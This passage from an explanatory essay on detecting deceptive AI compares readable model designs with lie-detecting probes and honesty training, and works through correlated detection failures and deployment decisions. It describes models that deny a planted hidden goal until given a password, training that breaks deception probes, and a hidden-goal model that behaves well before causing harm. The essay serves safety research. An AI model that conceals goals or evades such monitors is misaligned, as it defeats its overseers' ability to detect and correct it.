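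Coherence means that the representation respects logic or the rules of probability, gives the same answer when a sentence is rephrased, and works for compound sentences. If it gives "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must add up to one. Coherence is not enough by itself, because a representation of what is true in an imaginary world could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true in this one.

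Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects. If a high value meant "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic, nobody could use the representation to tell what a model believes about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical requirement and expect better tools could meet it in ways that today's probes can't. They also cite evidence that the direction of truth in a model's activations can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about the same cities.

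Use means that the model draws on the representation as it would on a belief when deciding what to write. Suppose a model chooses an umbrella when someone tells it that it is raining and offers it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its choice. Such tests are hard to design in general, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. For example, accurate beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two write different things.

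The table applies these requirements to one example of each design. The judgments are based on evidence from earlier sections, since Herrmann and Levinstein did not assess these systems.

| Requirement | "Australian cities" in Steerling-8B | List depth in OpenAI's sparse model | A probability from Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Doesn't apply, because a subject is neither true nor false | Right on short lists, wrong on long ones | Expected if training succeeds |
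| Coherence | Doesn't apply | Fails when a list grows | Holds for the ideal answer, approximate in the network |
| Uniformity | One variable for all texts, but about one subject | Limited to one task | One format for every subject, though "true" might change its meaning |
| Use | Known effect on the score of each word | Traced through the circuit and tested on new inputs | Ordinary code reads it before releasing an answer |

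The concept variable does worst. A variable for "Australian cities" should be active for both "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital", so it can't represent a belief about either. A developer could add a variable for the truth of a statement and train it on labelled facts, but it could fail in the same way as the probes that failed on negations. The developer would know how the variable affects the output, which is an advantage over a probe. But the variable would only raise the score of certain words, while a belief that Canberra is the capital should also affect the tourist's itinerary.

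In the sparse circuit, by contrast, researchers know how the model uses its measure of nesting depth, and they correctly predicted its mistakes. But the measure falls as a list grows longer, even if the depth stays the same, so it is more like a rough instrument reading than a belief about the list.

Scientist AI comes closest to replacing the measurement of beliefs, because it assigns probabilities to claims that can be true or false. The ideal posterior obeys the rules of probability exactly, but a trained network wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues describe the network's quick estimates as potentially incoherent, which is one reason they add the Explainer.

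Accuracy raises a deeper difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence instead of accurate, but decided against it because reasonableness is hard to test. It is unclear which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Bengio and colleagues define honesty by this kind of standard, the probability that the prior and the data support. In practice, LawZero would have to start with questions that have known answers, and good results on those would not settle whether Q had learned the right meaning of "true".

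So nobody has built the design that would satisfy most of the requirements. Steerling and the sparse models exist, but their readable variables serve other purposes.

### The models already in use

A more immediate limitation of design is that nobody built today's leading models this way. Most developers would have to start again, at a cost that depends heavily on the design. Sparse models need so much more computing power that a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. A concept layer is far cheaper. Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would make up less than 1% of the largest models' weights. The developer would still have to label the training text, as Guide Labs did for more than a trillion word fragments. Nobody has tested a concept layer in a model with more than 8 billion weights.

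Companies may also have commercial reasons not to build a fully honest model. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 meeting asked how willing companies would be to release models that never lie, since this might harm the models' personality. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks a model that couldn't imitate a deceptive person is probably impossible to build and probably undesirable. Novelists, for example, need villains who lie, so an honest design would have to separate playing a liar from lying, a distinction that many lie detectors also fail to make.

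A company that switches to an honest or readable design protects its own users, but a hospital that buys a model from someone else, or a government that has to assess one, can't retrain it. This is the best argument for detection, because a tester can examine a model even if its developer didn't plan for testing.

Detectors also have gaps in coverage. The AISI team had to train its probes and its question-based classifier separately for each model, including every model organism. It dropped one organism from the analysis because the model didn't lie consistently enough to provide training examples. An outsider who receives only text from a commercial model can't use a probe and may not see the chain of thought.

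Developers can also add parts of a design to a finished model by fine-tuning it for honesty, attaching an introspection adapter or connecting a sparse model to it with bridges. None of these makes the original network readable as a whole. A predictor used as a guardrail could be used most widely, since it could check text or proposed actions from any company's model, but it can use only the information it receives. FAR.AI showed the problem with a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. The model denied having a hidden goal under repeated questioning, and admitted it only after the tester typed a password. Although this habit is harmless, it shows that a model's text may contain little evidence of its goal.

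Models also change after release. A commenter on Nanda's essay about deceptive AI worried that interpretations would become outdated if models kept learning. Nanda replied that he would expect this only if the extra learning took a sizeable share of the computing power used in training, and that researchers could rerun their tools. In the coding experiments in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, reinforcement learning on a single kind of task was enough to break general deception probes, which gives some reason to doubt Nanda's expectation. Developers of a model designed to be interpretable would also have to repeat their measurements after further training, because their concept labels describe the model as it was when they measured it.

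### Lies that get past both

A developer could train a model to be honest and also run a lie detector on it, hoping the detector catches the lies that training fails to prevent. How well this works depends on how many of those lies the detector also misses.

In an invented example, an ordinary model tells 1,000 lies across 10,000 situations, and a detector catches 500 of them. Honesty training then reduces the number of lies to 100.

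If training removes lies without regard to how easy they are to detect, the detector will still catch about half of the 100 that remain and miss about 50. But suppose the detector catches lies that contradict something the model has just worked out, and honesty training also works best on those. Training might remove all 500 of them and 400 of the others. The detector would then miss all 100 that remain.

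| After honesty training | Lies told | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Both fail on the same lies | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| They fail on different lies | 100 | 100 | 0 |

It takes surprisingly little correlation to make the detector useless. Let a be the share of the original lies that survive training, b the share that the detector misses, and ρ the correlation between the two failures. The share that gets past both is

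ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, this equals 0.05 + 0.15ρ. Every surviving lie goes undetected once ρ reaches 1/3, a modest correlation in most research.

The correlated case would also mislead a developer who relied on the detector to check the training. The number of lies caught would fall from 500 to zero, and she would conclude that the training had removed every lie. If the failures were independent, the number would fall to 50, and she would know that some lies remained.

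Honesty training and lie detection both depend on the model registering that its statement is false, so both fail when it has no access to the cause of its answer. Training can also change the activations that a probe reads, as it did in the coding experiments. Cooney and colleagues suggest combining detection with training by using reinforcement learning to teach a model to confess when asked whether it lied. The combination might work better than either method alone, but the developer would need a separate way to check it.

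Other considerations suggest independence. A commenter on Nanda's essay notes that companies put great effort into making a model's text sound friendly, and suspects that its internal signals may stay more faithful because they are under less pressure. Methods that use different evidence may fail in different ways. A chain-of-thought judge can't detect a lie that needs no written reasoning, but a probe might. A probe in a middle layer could detect a belief that no longer appears in Steerling's concepts at the end of the network.

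A developer can measure the overlap only with known lies that survive honesty training. One team could train models to keep a secret despite that training, while a second team tried to catch them lying. Participants at FAR.AI's workshop rated this kind of contest above every other proposal for evaluating lie detectors. The second team would report the share of surviving lies that the detector catches, because the detector's average on ordinary test lies could be the same in all three rows of the table. This share would still be an estimate, since planted lies may differ from lies that arise by accident.

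### Why researchers disagree

Researchers who favour design think measuring beliefs comes too late. Guide Labs objects to treating the results of training as facts of nature that people can only observe. LawZero similarly objects to older plans to build a superintelligent system first and then contain it, and would rather train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences.

FAR.AI thinks detection would make better training possible. If developers could tell when a model was deceiving them, they could find failures, change the training and test again, as engineers do with other faults. FAR.AI also hopes that a detector robust enough to keep working through training could help make models honest, though it says research has not yet achieved this. It still considers releasing an untrusted model risky if only a lie detector is there to prevent harm.

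Nanda disagrees with both sides about how much certainty is available. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he writes that he used to think only interpretability could establish whether a model is safe, because a capable deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. He now thinks this argument holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers may find a circuit for deception, but they can't show that a model has none unless they know they haven't missed one. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

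One commenter suggested getting round this by running only the part of a model that researchers understood, if they understood 99.9% of it, and leaving out the rest, where deception might hide. This would turn interpretability into a method of design. Another participant replied that the best explanations so far cover something like 20 to 50% of the small parts they try to explain. Guide Labs has since had a similar problem with Steerling, whose residual it had to keep.

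Nanda's pessimism applies less directly to new designs than to probes. He says it is hard to know what a major change in how developers train language models might make possible, and Steerling and Scientist AI are attempts at such a change. He also doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

For now, he recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods that includes interpretability, because its errors are less correlated with those of other tests. Three independent methods that each miss half of all lies would together miss one in eight, but if they all missed the same lies, they would still miss half. The value of a portfolio depends on how much the methods' errors overlap, which developers have yet to measure.

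His later *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains why his team gave up trying to understand models completely and turned to methods it can test on current ones. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* objects that using a probe without a deep understanding of the model only postpones the work of gaining that understanding until someone has to validate the probe. The AISI study supports this objection, since much of its effort went into establishing whether its test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Readable designs shift some of this work to the model's construction, but someone still has to validate the labels.

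Some proposals use design to make detection easier. A group at the FAR.AI workshop suggested limiting how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass and keeping its written reasoning readable and faithful, so that a monitor can catch any planning that matters. The architecture would then support the monitoring of written reasoning, which already works fairly well. OpenAI's use of looping in GPT-6 Astra does the opposite, because it lets the model do more reasoning in a single pass.

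### What each decision requires

People have to decide whether to use a model for a particular purpose, which rarely requires knowing everything it believes. Some of these decisions require much less evidence than others.

| Decision | What could be enough | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an assistant may answer questions that people can look up | Honesty training and factual tests | The tests include pressure like the teacher's |
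| Whether to reject a hiring model because it uses gender | A readable design | The gender variable has little leakage, and little information bypasses it |
| Whether to withhold a dangerous answer | A predictor used as a guardrail | Its estimates of harm are reliable |
| Which transcripts a person should read | A lie detector | Flagged transcripts contain more lies than others |
| Whether to buy another company's model | Behavioural tests and a lie detector | The buyer has enough access |
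| Whether to trust a model that could do great harm if it had a hidden goal | No current method | Someone can show with high confidence that it has no such goal |

Honesty training is enough for the first decision because errors have limited consequences and outsiders can find them. The hiring decision requires a trustworthy variable for gender but no variable for belief. Steerling might be a starting point. It would need new tests, though, because its unnamed concepts and residual could also encode gender.

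A mediocre detector can be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person reads. When lies were rare, only about one in thirteen flags from the probe in the first section was right. But a person who read the flagged transcripts would still find eight lies, compared with about one in the same number of transcripts picked at random. Most of the wrong flags would only waste the reader's time, so this use fits AISI's weak hope. Nardo, Parrack and jordinne list 18 uses for deception probes in a 2025 essay, many with similarly modest requirements.

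The last decision, such as whether to let a model supervise its successor's training, is much harder. If the model had a hidden goal, it could behave well for months, and then a single lapse might do lasting damage. Factual tests wouldn't reveal the goal, and concept labels might not include it. The strong hope for lie detectors is that they could confidently rule out such a goal, but current ones are far from doing so. Honesty training can't rule it out either, because the developer would still have to show that the training worked on this particular goal.

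She could instead limit what the model can do, so that a hidden goal would matter less. These limits don't require knowing what the model believes. FAR.AI considers them a last line of defence and says current ones can't provide high confidence. A developer without a better method may have to keep a person in charge of the successor's training.
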